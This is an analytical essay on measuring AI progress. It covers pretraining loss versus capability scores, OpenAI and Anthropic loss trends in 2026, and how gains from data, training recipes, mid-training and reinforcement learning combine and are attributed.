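GPT-4.5, by contrast, has a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher. Neither is a reasoning model, so this difference is a fairly direct measure of how much a better base raised the score at the time. o3 has a weaker base than GPT-4.5 but scores 12 points higher, so its gain over GPT-4o is about twice as large as GPT-4.5's. There is no public score for GPT-4.5 with o3's training, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the two gains would have added up.

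Anthropic's Sonnet models show the same pattern. Three consecutive releases have a loss of 0.279, while their scores rise from 130 to 140.5. Most of the rise came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. Ord compared it with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usually nicknamed "Claude 3.6 Sonnet". He had to assume that the two shared a base model, and their equal losses make that more likely.

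Ranking recent models by loss can also put them in the wrong order. Anthropic's internal model from August 2026 has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points lower, though that difference is small enough to be noise. Fable 5.2 has almost exactly the same loss as the August model but scores 3.6 points higher, perhaps because Anthropic's post-training improved in between.

### Ivanov's regression

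These pairs come from two companies, and most of them are from the years when reasoning models were new. Ivanov looked for the same effect in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Outsiders can run the base versions of these models, so he measured their losses himself. He used only text from after every model's knowledge cutoff and converted the results to a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. He then fitted a linear equation for the finished model's score on the public index:

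ECI = a − b × (base model's loss) + c × (release date)

The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. The constant c is estimated at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. A model released a year after another with an equally good base should therefore score about 6.9 points higher.

Over the same period, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. Capability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast, with an interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, assuming his result also holds for closed models.

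The constant c, and therefore the 52%, includes everything that improved over time without lowering the loss, not just reinforcement learning. Longer answers, better harnesses, post-training on examples from stronger models and tuning to the benchmarks themselves would all count towards it. Ivanov estimated the 6.9 from all 19 models but the 13.3 from the record-setting ones, so the other 48% also includes any difference between typical and leading developers and isn't a direct measure of pretraining.

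The equation also assumes that a year of other improvements adds the same number of points to every base model. If reinforcement learning works better on a stronger base model, as Khatri and colleagues' experiments suggest, a limit on loss would slow progress more than the equation predicts.

Ivanov's sample begins after developers had learned to train reasoning models. The change from GPT-4o to o3 raised the public index by 18 points in eleven months, almost three times Ivanov's rate, while loss stayed nearly constant. That was a one-time change in method, so Ivanov's slower rate is probably a better guide to an ordinary year. Closed developers may still gain faster than he estimates because they can afford more reinforcement learning. When he limited the analysis to a single company's models, the estimate sometimes moved noticeably, though its error range always included 52%.

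### The steep fall in 2026

OpenAI's loss hardly changed for most of 2023 to 2025 and then dropped quickly. Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the published values, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The first line falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026, and the second falls by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as steeply. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

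The ratio is so large partly because OpenAI's earlier progress was so slow. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, about as much as the first line falls over its entire span of more than three years. After that, the figure changed little, except with GPT-4.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees almost no difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released nearly three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, and that its pretraining started improving again with GPT-5.3.

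Anthropic's curve bends much less. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, which had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026. It then fell about twice as fast, by 0.043 a year, to the internal model of November. The acceleration is smaller if measured to Fable 5.2, the strongest released model. These rates use only the first and last points, so they are rougher than METR's fits. Including internal models may exaggerate the acceleration, since they probably appear on the chart at an earlier stage than released models do. Techkoll reports that METR also found a faster but less clear fall for Anthropic in 2026, and thinks Anthropic's steadier earlier progress may explain part of the difference.

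Over a longer period, the two companies' losses fell by similar percentages. OpenAI's fell by 15.6% between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's fell by 15.1% between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.2. Both periods lasted between a year and a half and two years. The companies measure loss in different units and on different text, and using percentages corrects only for the units. OpenAI seems to have made most of its improvement in under a year, while Anthropic's was spread over the whole period.

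That fits the explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). gw considers it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from around March 2026, when METR's line bends. OpenAI could then have applied its accumulated research and unused computing power in several overlapping runs. About five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is enough time for a large run, since outsiders usually estimate that one takes three to four months.

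gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it. If it is right, much of the steep fall was catching up, and OpenAI can't repeat it with the same stored research. Pachocki thinks a similar avalanche of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, and OpenAI's internal model is at 0.732. If loss keeps falling at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, the next models would reach that range in about two and a half to four months. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, they would take between one and a half and two and a half years.

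### Why the capability scores did not bend

If OpenAI's base models suddenly started improving seven times as fast, the finished models should have improved faster too. But neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching acceleration at that time, as Techkoll reports. One possible explanation, from a METR research note of 5 December, is that models differ in how well they use many output tokens as well as in how well they predict a single one. Benchmark scores depend on both abilities, while loss measures only the second.

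Suppose, with made-up numbers, that OpenAI's models gained 13 points in 2025 from using tokens better and 2 from better base models, then 5 and 10 in 2026. The index would rise by 15 points both years, even though loss fell much faster in 2026. This requires one kind of progress to slow down just as the other speeds up. A company could cause that by moving researchers and chips from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, but it would be a strange coincidence if the two kinds of progress were independent. METR's researchers present the idea as a hypothesis in an unfinished note.

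The published figures also suggest that each further reduction in loss on code may now add less general capability. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and AECI rose by 10 points. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points, bringing the score to about 199. Astra scored 176.4, and some of its gain over o3 surely came from better post-training, so the benefit of a given drop in loss must have shrunk by at least half. One reason could be that OpenAI's models improved faster at predicting code than at everything else.

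### Is the fall an artefact?

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible. A simpler version of the objection is that newer models train on more code, so their loss on code falls even if their understanding of other subjects stays the same. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided comparing losses for this reason.

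Ivanov's measurements are partly reassuring. He calculated losses on three categories of data (web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture), using three datasets for each. Losses in the three categories correlated strongly, and his result hardly changed when he switched between them. But losses on single datasets agreed less consistently, and OpenAI's curve uses only one. His test also covers open models from many developers, so it can't rule out that OpenAI in particular trained on much more code in 2026.

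A rough calculation gives some reason to doubt the size of the fall in loss. GPT-4.5 had perhaps ten times the effective compute of GPT-4, and its loss was about 0.034 lower. If every tenfold increase lowers the loss by the same amount, getting from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra would take roughly 2,400 times as much effective compute. GPT-4's published loss is rounded, and that alone means the multiple could be anywhere from 900 to 9,000. The estimate is probably too low, because each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by less.

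Larger runs can account for only a small part of that. If frontier training compute had kept growing at its usual pace, the biggest runs of 2026 would have used about five to ten times as much as GPT-4.5. Better recipes and data would have to supply the remaining factor of roughly 100 to 2,000 in 21 months. Epoch AI's best guess for software progress is tenfold a year, or only about 56-fold over that time, and it includes post-training, which doesn't affect loss. Progress may have been that fast, but a training mixture with more and better code would also reduce the loss on OpenAI's own code, without such a large general improvement.

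Both companies plot loss against date. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, which would show directly how much of the fall came from bigger runs. Bigger runs probably explain little of the fall in Anthropic's loss, since most of its 2026 models stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP.

The tokenizer is a less convincing explanation. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the different tokenizers of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and usually splits a text into fewer tokens. Suppose it splits a file into 950 tokens instead of 1,000, and two models, one using each tokenizer, predict the file equally well. If the model with the old tokenizer has a loss of 0.91 per token, the model with the new one has a loss of 0.958, because the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens.

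An uncorrected switch would therefore have hidden progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That might partly explain why the curve looks so flat in those years, but it can't explain a steep fall two years later. To produce the whole drop from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI would have had to adopt a tokenizer that splits code into 19% more tokens, which would make every text take more computation to process. A single switch would also lower the loss only once, but the loss kept falling, to 0.732 in the internal model.

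OpenAI acknowledges that it has only a small amount of held-out data, according to Mowshowitz. The small sample is less of a problem for comparing models, because they all predict the same text. If it happens to contain unusually difficult code, all the losses rise and the differences between models stay about the same. Chance could easily explain the gap of 0.002 between o1 and o3, but not a gap of 0.14. A small sample is more of a problem if it is unrepresentative. For example, if AI systems wrote some of the code in it, newer models that trained on similar synthetic code would predict it more accurately.

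Anthropic's figures are the best evidence that the fall in loss is real, since a different company found a similar percentage decline on different code. The sudden bend is less certain, because it is much weaker in Anthropic's data and absent from the capability indexes. OpenAI's base models almost certainly improved a great deal in 2026, but probably by less than their loss on code suggests.

### What loss captures

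Pachocki treats loss as the closest available measure of a model's underlying intelligence. It summarises many abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it might help them anticipate abilities that no benchmark tests yet. Each large drop in loss on OpenAI's chart came with new abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

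Those matches are clear only in hindsight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, observes that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. According to Du (2024), some abilities appear only once a model's loss is low enough, so developers can't predict all of them by extrapolating from models with higher losses. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore a guess about when something important will happen, with little indication of what it will be.

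Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also thinks it reflects capability much better than training compute does, because algorithms have improved so quickly. But he sees loss as a lower bound on what a finished model can do, since developers can add a lot more ability through reinforcement learning after pretraining. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

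The two views are largely compatible. Pachocki himself says that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, doesn't reduce the model's loss. Kaplan cites OpenAI's finding that models with lower losses can do more tasks without writing out steps. Loss seems to track what a model can work out internally before it produces the next token. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to link thousands of such predictions into a solution. A developer can improve either ability, and it's impossible to tell from a benchmark score which one improved.

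They disagree more about what would happen if loss became a limit. Kaplan expects developers to respond with smaller, cheaper base models and much more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous because a mistake in one reward can teach a model bad behaviour. Developers could also raise the reported loss without making the product worse. For example, they could shrink the parameter updates less towards the end of pretraining, and reinforcement learning might make up the difference afterwards. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model.

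## How the gains combine

Compute-efficiency gains multiply if each improvement works equally well whatever else a developer has changed. Patel and Han trained models using combinations of recipes and text corpora from different years. They measured a 12.0-fold gain from six years of better data and a 3.7-fold gain from six years of better recipes. If these gains multiply, the 2025 recipe with 2025 data should match the 2019 recipe with 2019 data using about 1/44 of the compute.

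Patel and Han sum this up by saying that 3.24 times more of the efficiency gains came from data than from model improvements. The 3.24 is simply 12.0 divided by 3.7. A reader could easily take it to mean that data's share was 76% (3.24 parts out of 4.24), but factors that multiply only add up to a total after conversion to logarithms:

log 12.0 + log 3.7 = 1.079 + 0.568 = 1.647

Data accounts for 66% of the doublings in efficiency (1.079/1.647). The 3.24 figure describes the same result, but as the ratio of the two factors.

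The combined gain is often smaller than the product of the separate gains. When Patel and Han changed data and recipes together, efficiency rose only about 15-fold. The effects on test scores were close to additive. If scores rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, the efficiency gains would therefore multiply. But scores may rise slowly just above the level of random guessing and faster after that, in which case the same number of extra points would correspond to a smaller factor of compute for a better model. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall with architectures and optimizers. The gains they measured one at a time multiply to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave 7.9-fold.

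Developers also tend to measure changes one at a time. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes testing each change on a "ladder" of increasingly large models. The developer adopts a change only if its gain holds across model sizes and it doesn't harm stability or benchmark scores. Smaller models get a proportionally smaller pool of text, so a filter that would leave too little text for the final run also does poorly in the small tests.

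Multiplying gains that were all measured against the same baseline can overstate the total gain. A developer could instead add each accepted change to the baseline before testing the next. The gains would then multiply exactly to the total, but the size of each would depend on the order in which the changes were tested.

### Why credit depends on the order

Suppose a developer can add reinforcement learning (RL) to a model, enlarge its base, or do both, with these made-up scores:

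| | Old base | Larger base |
|---|---|---|
| Without RL | 30 | 40 |
| With RL | 35 | 60 |

If the developer adds RL first, RL contributes 5 points and the larger base then contributes 25. If it enlarges the base first, the base contributes 10 points and RL contributes 20. Both splits are valid and add up to the full 30-point gain. Banks have the same problem when they explain why a new forecast differs from the last one. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) shows that replacing a forecast's inputs one by one always explains the full difference, but the amount credited to each input can change greatly with the order.

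The usual remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Here RL gets (5 + 20)/2 = 12.5 points and the larger base gets (25 + 10)/2 = 17.5. An MIT study of public data on AI models uses the same method. Calculating the values by experiment quickly becomes expensive because every combination of factors needs a separate model. Two factors need four models, and ten need 1,024.

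The average doesn't show how much the factors depend on each other. In the example, RL alone adds 5 points and the larger base alone adds 10, but doing both adds 30. The Shapley value splits the extra 15 points equally, which credits RL with 12.5 points and the larger base with 17.5. The values would be the same if each change always added that amount, with or without the other. But a developer deciding whether to use RL needs to know that it will add 5 points on the old base or 20 on the larger one, rather than 12.5 on either.

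The part of the gain that requires both changes is 50% when measured in points and 47% on the logistic scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the dependence is not just a result of measuring in points.

Averaging over orders can also include orders that never happen. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) gives the example of a model that trains on the same data in two successive stages. The first stage adds 5 units of value and the second only 1, because the model has already learned most of what the data teaches. If the second stage would have added 5 units to the untrained model, the Shapley value credits each stage with 3. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) proposes a version that leaves out impossible orders. For the stages of a single training run, that may leave only the order that actually happened. More orders are possible between two generations of models, because a developer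 can apply its new RL methods to last year's base model.

Patel and Han's factors overlap, whereas those in the made-up example reinforce each other. Starting from 2019, better data gives a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipe then adds a factor of only 15/12.0 = 1.25. In the other order, the recipe gives a factor of 3.7 and the data adds about 4.1. On a log scale, data's share of the 15-fold gain is 92% if it is added first and 52% if it is added second. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, is 72%. The 66% figure holds only if the two separate gains multiply, for a total of 44 instead of 15.

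Small errors matter more when researchers measure how factors interact, because the calculation combines four scores and its random error is twice that of a single score. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) tested whether removing part of a model's attention mechanism changed the benefit of presenting the training data differently. The estimated interaction was −0.69, but 53 of the 140 sets of parameters the models shared had started from different values, even though the models used the same random seed. Once the researchers copied the starting values across, the estimate became 0.07, with an error range that included zero.

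### What a better base does for RL

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied pretraining and RL together in chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to a billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on reasoning written as chess moves, and then trained them with RL on puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they fitted the formula

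score = f + g × log₁₀(RL compute / reference compute)

Here f is the score at a chosen reference amount of RL compute, and it rises as pretraining loss falls. The slope g is the points gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens and was slightly higher for larger models. Suppose g is 4 for a briefly pretrained model and 6 for one pretrained for longer. A hundredfold increase in RL compute then adds 8 points to the first model's score and 12 to the second's. The extra 4 points require both longer pretraining and more RL.

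The same pattern appeared in a billion-parameter language model that Shen and colleagues trained on mathematical text, across checkpoints from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. The pattern did not hold on easy chess puzzles, where the strongest models already scored near the maximum.

More pretraining can also reduce what RL adds. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) used computer-generated arithmetic problems to control exactly what their models had seen. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on problems of 2 to 10 steps. On new problems of that length, RL made the models more reliable but didn't increase the share they could solve at least once in 128 attempts. RL on problems of 11 to 14 steps, just beyond the pretraining range, raised that share by up to 42% on longer problems.

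They also tested whether RL could carry a skill into an unfamiliar setting, such as the same arithmetic about a school instead of a zoo. RL failed when the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, it worked even on 20-step problems, although the pretraining data included only the simplest problems in that setting. A small change in the pretraining data can thus determine whether RL helps at all, even though it might barely change the model's scores before RL.

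On easier tasks, RL may work even on a weak base model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL improved a billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone matched fine-tuning followed by RL when the model had one attempt per problem. Before that point, some runs failed to improve at all, depending on the random seed. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the gains from RL depend on how well the base model suits the problems, as well as on total compute. An RL curve fitted to one base model therefore does not reliably predict the results for another.

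*PRISM* (2026) tested mid-training, the late phase of pretraining with more selective text, on six model families. Mid-training raised the average score on six benchmarks by 14 to 18 points, and RL then added 8 to 12. Part of the RL gain depended on mid-training, since RL without it was much less effective and left most models' AIME scores near zero. After RL, models that had science text in their mid-training mixture scored 17 to 28 points higher on the science test GPQA than models that didn't.

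The measured benefit of mid-training depends on the test. In *MidTool* (2026), mid-trained models began RL with higher rewards and learned faster, but models without mid-training nearly caught up on the training tasks. On three outside tests of tool use, the mid-trained models were still clearly better after RL. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) found that a mid-trained model kept a lead of about two points on a programming benchmark through 20 steps of RL. The lead would stay constant if the gains from mid-training and RL simply added, but 20 steps were too few to measure RL's contribution.

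### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Ai2 published scores for its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after every stage of training. *Olmo 3* uses different tests for the base model and the finished one, so the first two columns below can't be compared with the others. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Stage | Mathematics (base) | Code (base) | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFBench |
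|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 48.4 | 29.8 | – | – | – |
| Mid-training | 69.7 | 39.7 | – | – | – |
| Long-context training | 61.4 | 39.7 | – | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on examples | – | – | 66.2 | 75.8 | 37.0 |
| Preference tuning | – | – | 70.7 | 81.9 | 34.4 |
| RL, 750 steps | – | – | 72.5 | 83.5 | 47.6 |
| RL, 2,300 steps | – | – | 78.1 | 83.3 | 68.1 |

Mid-training raised the mathematics score by 21 points with less than 4% as many tokens as pretraining. Some of that gain came from averaging the parameters of two separate mid-training runs, which scored 66.8 and 65.4 on their own and 69.7 when averaged. Mid-training could have such a large effect because the model had already been trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, so its small token count doesn't mean it could replace pretraining.

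Long-context training then lowered the base model's mathematics score by 8 points, but it extended the length of text the model could handle from 8,192 tokens to 65,536. In the later AIME tests, the model could write up to 32,768 tokens, four times its original limit, so this stage was probably necessary for the long reasoning behind its final scores.

Olmo 3's AIME score was already 66.2 before its own RL training began. Most of its fine-tuning examples contained reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, both of which had been trained with RL. Counting gains by training stage therefore attributes this ability to fine-tuning, even though much of it came from other companies' RL.

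Preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered the IFBench score slightly. But Ai2 found that RL improved the model more after preference tuning than directly after fine-tuning, so preference tuning probably helped the final model more than its own scores suggest. RL then doubled the IFBench score and raised AIME by 7.4 points, but it barely changed the LiveCodeBench score and reduced the score on a test of chat quality from 78.6 to 69.1. Ai2 stopped Olmo 3's RL training after 2,300 steps because it ran out of compute, and performance had not fully levelled off.

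A newer open model shows some of the same effects. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model from the chip company AMD, with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active. The model's GSM8K score rose from 70.9 to 77.1 in mid-training, then fell to 62.8 when AMD extended its context window. Training on another 20 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and code, raised the score to 81.5, but the model lost some long-context ability.

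RL on instruction following alone raised the score on IFEval, an instruction test, from 77.1 to 84.1 but cut the AIME 2025 score from 73.2 to 65.2. To keep both abilities, Liu and colleagues started again from the pre-RL model and trained it as a student with two teachers. The RL-trained model scored the student's attempts at instruction tasks, and a frozen copy of the pre-RL model scored its attempts at everything else. The student reached 83.7 on IFEval and 73.4 on AIME 2025.

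Preference tuning also interacted with the architecture. The ordinary recipe made Instella-MoE less accurate, though it had not done so with a dense model. The mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among the experts was still running, and it changed the top-ranked expert for 54% of tokens. When Liu and colleagues turned it off, that share fell to 5% and preference tuning improved the model. An ablation of the architecture during pretraining would not have revealed the problem.

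### Gains that show up in another stage

Some architectural changes improve a model mainly by making RL more efficient. In standard attention, a model that writes 100,000 tokens compares each one with 50,000 earlier tokens on average, which makes 5 billion comparisons in each attention layer. DeepSeek's sparse attention limits each token to 2,048 earlier positions, which reduces the total to about 200 million, or about 25 times fewer. At a million tokens, the total is about 240 times smaller. The overall reduction in computation is less than this because the model also has to select the positions, and attention is only part of its arithmetic. Still, a developer can run more or longer RL attempts with the same chips. The resulting improvement appears after RL, so outsiders will probably credit it to RL rather than the architecture.

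AMD made a change of this kind to Instella-MoE by rearranging the connections between layers so that chips could compute while exchanging data. After 200 billion tokens of training, the average score was 50.38 with the change and 50.33 without it, so the change had almost no effect on quality for the same amount of training. But it made pretraining 12.7% faster and let the finished model process prompts up to 39% faster.

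RL also affects pretraining decisions. Patel and Han write that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times more data than the compute-optimal amount, partly to save compute in RL. Strict quality filters leave too little text for such long training, so a developer that plans a lot of RL may have to accept lower-quality web pages.

Models trained with RL can in turn write training data for their successors. Olmo 3's mid-training mixture included reasoning written by models, to prepare the base model for later stages. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), models that first trained on their own solutions, written with a variety of methods, solved 48.1% of problems at least once in 64 attempts after RL, compared with 44.2% for models trained with RL alone. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) uses RL during mid-training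 itself, to teach a model to reason about ordinary pretraining text.

This makes it hard to divide credit between generations. Suppose a model learns through RL to solve a kind of physics problem, and the developer adds 10 million of its correct solutions to the next model's pretraining text. The new base model will have a lower loss on physics and score higher before any RL. Someone comparing the two base models would credit the whole improvement to data, although the developer could not have produced that data without the earlier RL.

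### Dividing a fixed budget

The stages also compete for compute. Shen and colleagues looked for the best way to split a fixed budget between pretraining and RL. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. At small budgets, the pretrained model was too weak a base for RL, while at large budgets the small network gained little from pretraining on more games.

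A simplified case shows what determines the share. Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds a points to the final score and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds b points. The best share for RL is then

b / (a + b)

With a = 30 and b = 10, a quarter of the budget should go to RL, whatever its size. The best share rises with the budget only if the returns to pretraining shrink faster than those to RL. In Shen and colleagues' fitted model, which also allows the network to grow with the budget, the best share rose only from about 20% for a network of 50 million parameters to 28% for one of 680 million. Those budgets went up to 10²¹ FLOP, so the percentages are weak evidence about frontier models.

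The best division also depends on the goal. When the test was whether a chess model could solve a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, extra pretraining often helped more than extra RL. In Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the two stages competing for compute were mid-training and RL. They counted the compute for one RL problem, with six attempts of up to 2,048 tokens each, as equal to

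5/3 × 6 × 2,048 = 20,480

tokens of mid-training. Giving 20% of the budget to RL produced the most reliable answers on problems slightly longer than those in pretraining. For much longer problems, 80% worked better, and combining the two stages beat RL alone by 10.8%.

The rise in score during RL overstates the gain from using RL, because the same compute could have gone to pretraining. Suppose a base model scores 50 and RL raises it to 60. If longer pretraining with the same compute would have raised it to 53, using RL gained 7 points, not 10. Reports that give scores for each stage almost never include one for the model with longer pretraining.

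## Estimating each factor's share from public data

Outsiders compare released models, using published scores and known or estimated training compute, because they can't retrain a frontier model with one ingredient changed. One method is to track the least compute needed to reach a fixed score. The other is to fit an equation that predicts scores from compute, release date and sometimes the developer.

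### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

In the tracking method, a researcher picks a score, finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier one, and draws a line through them. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* repeats this at many score levels, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It estimates that the compute needed falls roughly 16- to 60-fold a year.

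Each line is usually based on a handful of models, so a single pair can distort it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives an example of what a careless version of the method would produce. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the efficiency gain would be 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

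An inefficient starting model also exaggerates the fall. Epoch AI puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 22 times its estimate for GPT-4. A later model that matches Grok 3 with a more typical compute budget will seem far more efficient, even if its developer has only avoided xAI's mistakes.

### Ho and colleagues' regression

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted an equation to 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They took the 2022 scaling formula, in which loss depends on the parameters N and the training tokens D, and added time:

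L = A/N^α × e^(−a × t) + B/D^β × e^(−b × t)

Here t is the number of years since the start. Both penalties shrink as methods improve, even if N and D stay the same. In the second term, a year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the number of tokens by e^(b/β).

In Ho and colleagues' preferred model, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is about a 2.7-fold reduction each year. The conference version of the paper gives a wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

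When extended over 2014 to 2023, the gains from better methods were equivalent to using about 22,000 times more compute. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, which accounts for 58% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide up the improvement between pairs of models. Larger networks and more data accounted for 59% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 LSTM, and 93% from an early Transformer to GPT-3.

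No comparison in the data directly shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, so the 22,000-fold estimate depends on the fitted trend. The equation also can't distinguish gains from better text and gains from better use of the same text. Larger runs and better methods usually arrived together, so small changes in the fit can change how much of the improvement is attributed to each.

### Developers choose their own compute

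The equation assumes that every developer's methods are equally good in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption can badly bias the result because developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

The fit underestimates the value of data if developers with better methods use less of it. A developer with excellent methods might lead the market with a modest amount of data, while a rival with weaker methods needs far more to build an equally good model. The extra data then appears to have had no effect, and the fit attributes too much of the general improvement to the passage of time. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, these errors are reversed. Whitfill thinks either pattern is plausible.

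He simulated both, using the real dataset sizes and dates and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimate was 93% a year when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5.

To estimate the error roughly, Whitfill compared values of β. Controlled experiments give about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. With b = 0.04, a year of progress would be equivalent to e¹ ≈ 2.7 times more data if β is 0.04, but only 1.11 times more if β is 0.37. On this reasoning, Ho and colleagues overstated the growth rate about ninefold. A researcher who co-wrote the original study calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter.

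But the factor of nine is probably too high. Ho and colleagues left out E, the loss that no model can avoid, so their exponent describes how the whole loss responds to data, while the experimental 0.37 describes only the part above E. The corrected scaling formula gives an exponent of only about 0.014 for how Chinchilla's whole loss would fall with more data, so selection bias isn't needed to explain a value of 0.04. Whitfill calls the comparison a first pass, but his general objection still applies to nearly every estimate from public data. He suggests running experiments, or finding an event that changed a developer's compute without changing its methods, as a late delivery of chips might.

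### Estimates from 3-fold to 20-fold a year

Epoch AI collected the main estimates of how fast the required training compute falls. The table also includes a later regression by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Most ranges are 95% intervals, but MIRI's is an 80% interval around its author's overall guess of 20.

| Source | Method | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Regression on loss | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
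| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Regression | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Main statistical model | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Least compute | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Simple regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| MIRI | Least compute | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used three methods and got estimates of 6, 10 and 20, so the result depends heavily on the method. Epoch AI attributes the spread mainly to a shortage of good data. The estimates require each model's training compute, its release date and its score on a test that stays useful for years, but developers seldom publish training compute and most benchmarks saturate too quickly.

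The estimates also cover post-training poorly. Epoch AI knows of only one estimate of its yearly gain, a threefold figure that Anthropic called informal and did not explain. Epoch AI's own best guess of tenfold a year for all software progress is partly a judgement about what the published studies miss.

A comparison of two OpenAI models supports at least the lower estimates. The small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU. Epoch AI used other GPT models to estimate how much compute the older approach would have needed for the same score, which gives a 2- to 5-fold gain in compute efficiency per year.

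### Mertens and colleagues on 809 models

The most detailed attempt to divide the credit is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their equation is

ln(s / (1 − s)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + model

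where s is the score after a correction for guessing and C is the training compute, calculated as 6 × N × D. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period term covers methods that spread through the whole field, the developer term covers a company's lasting advantage, and the model term is whatever remains.

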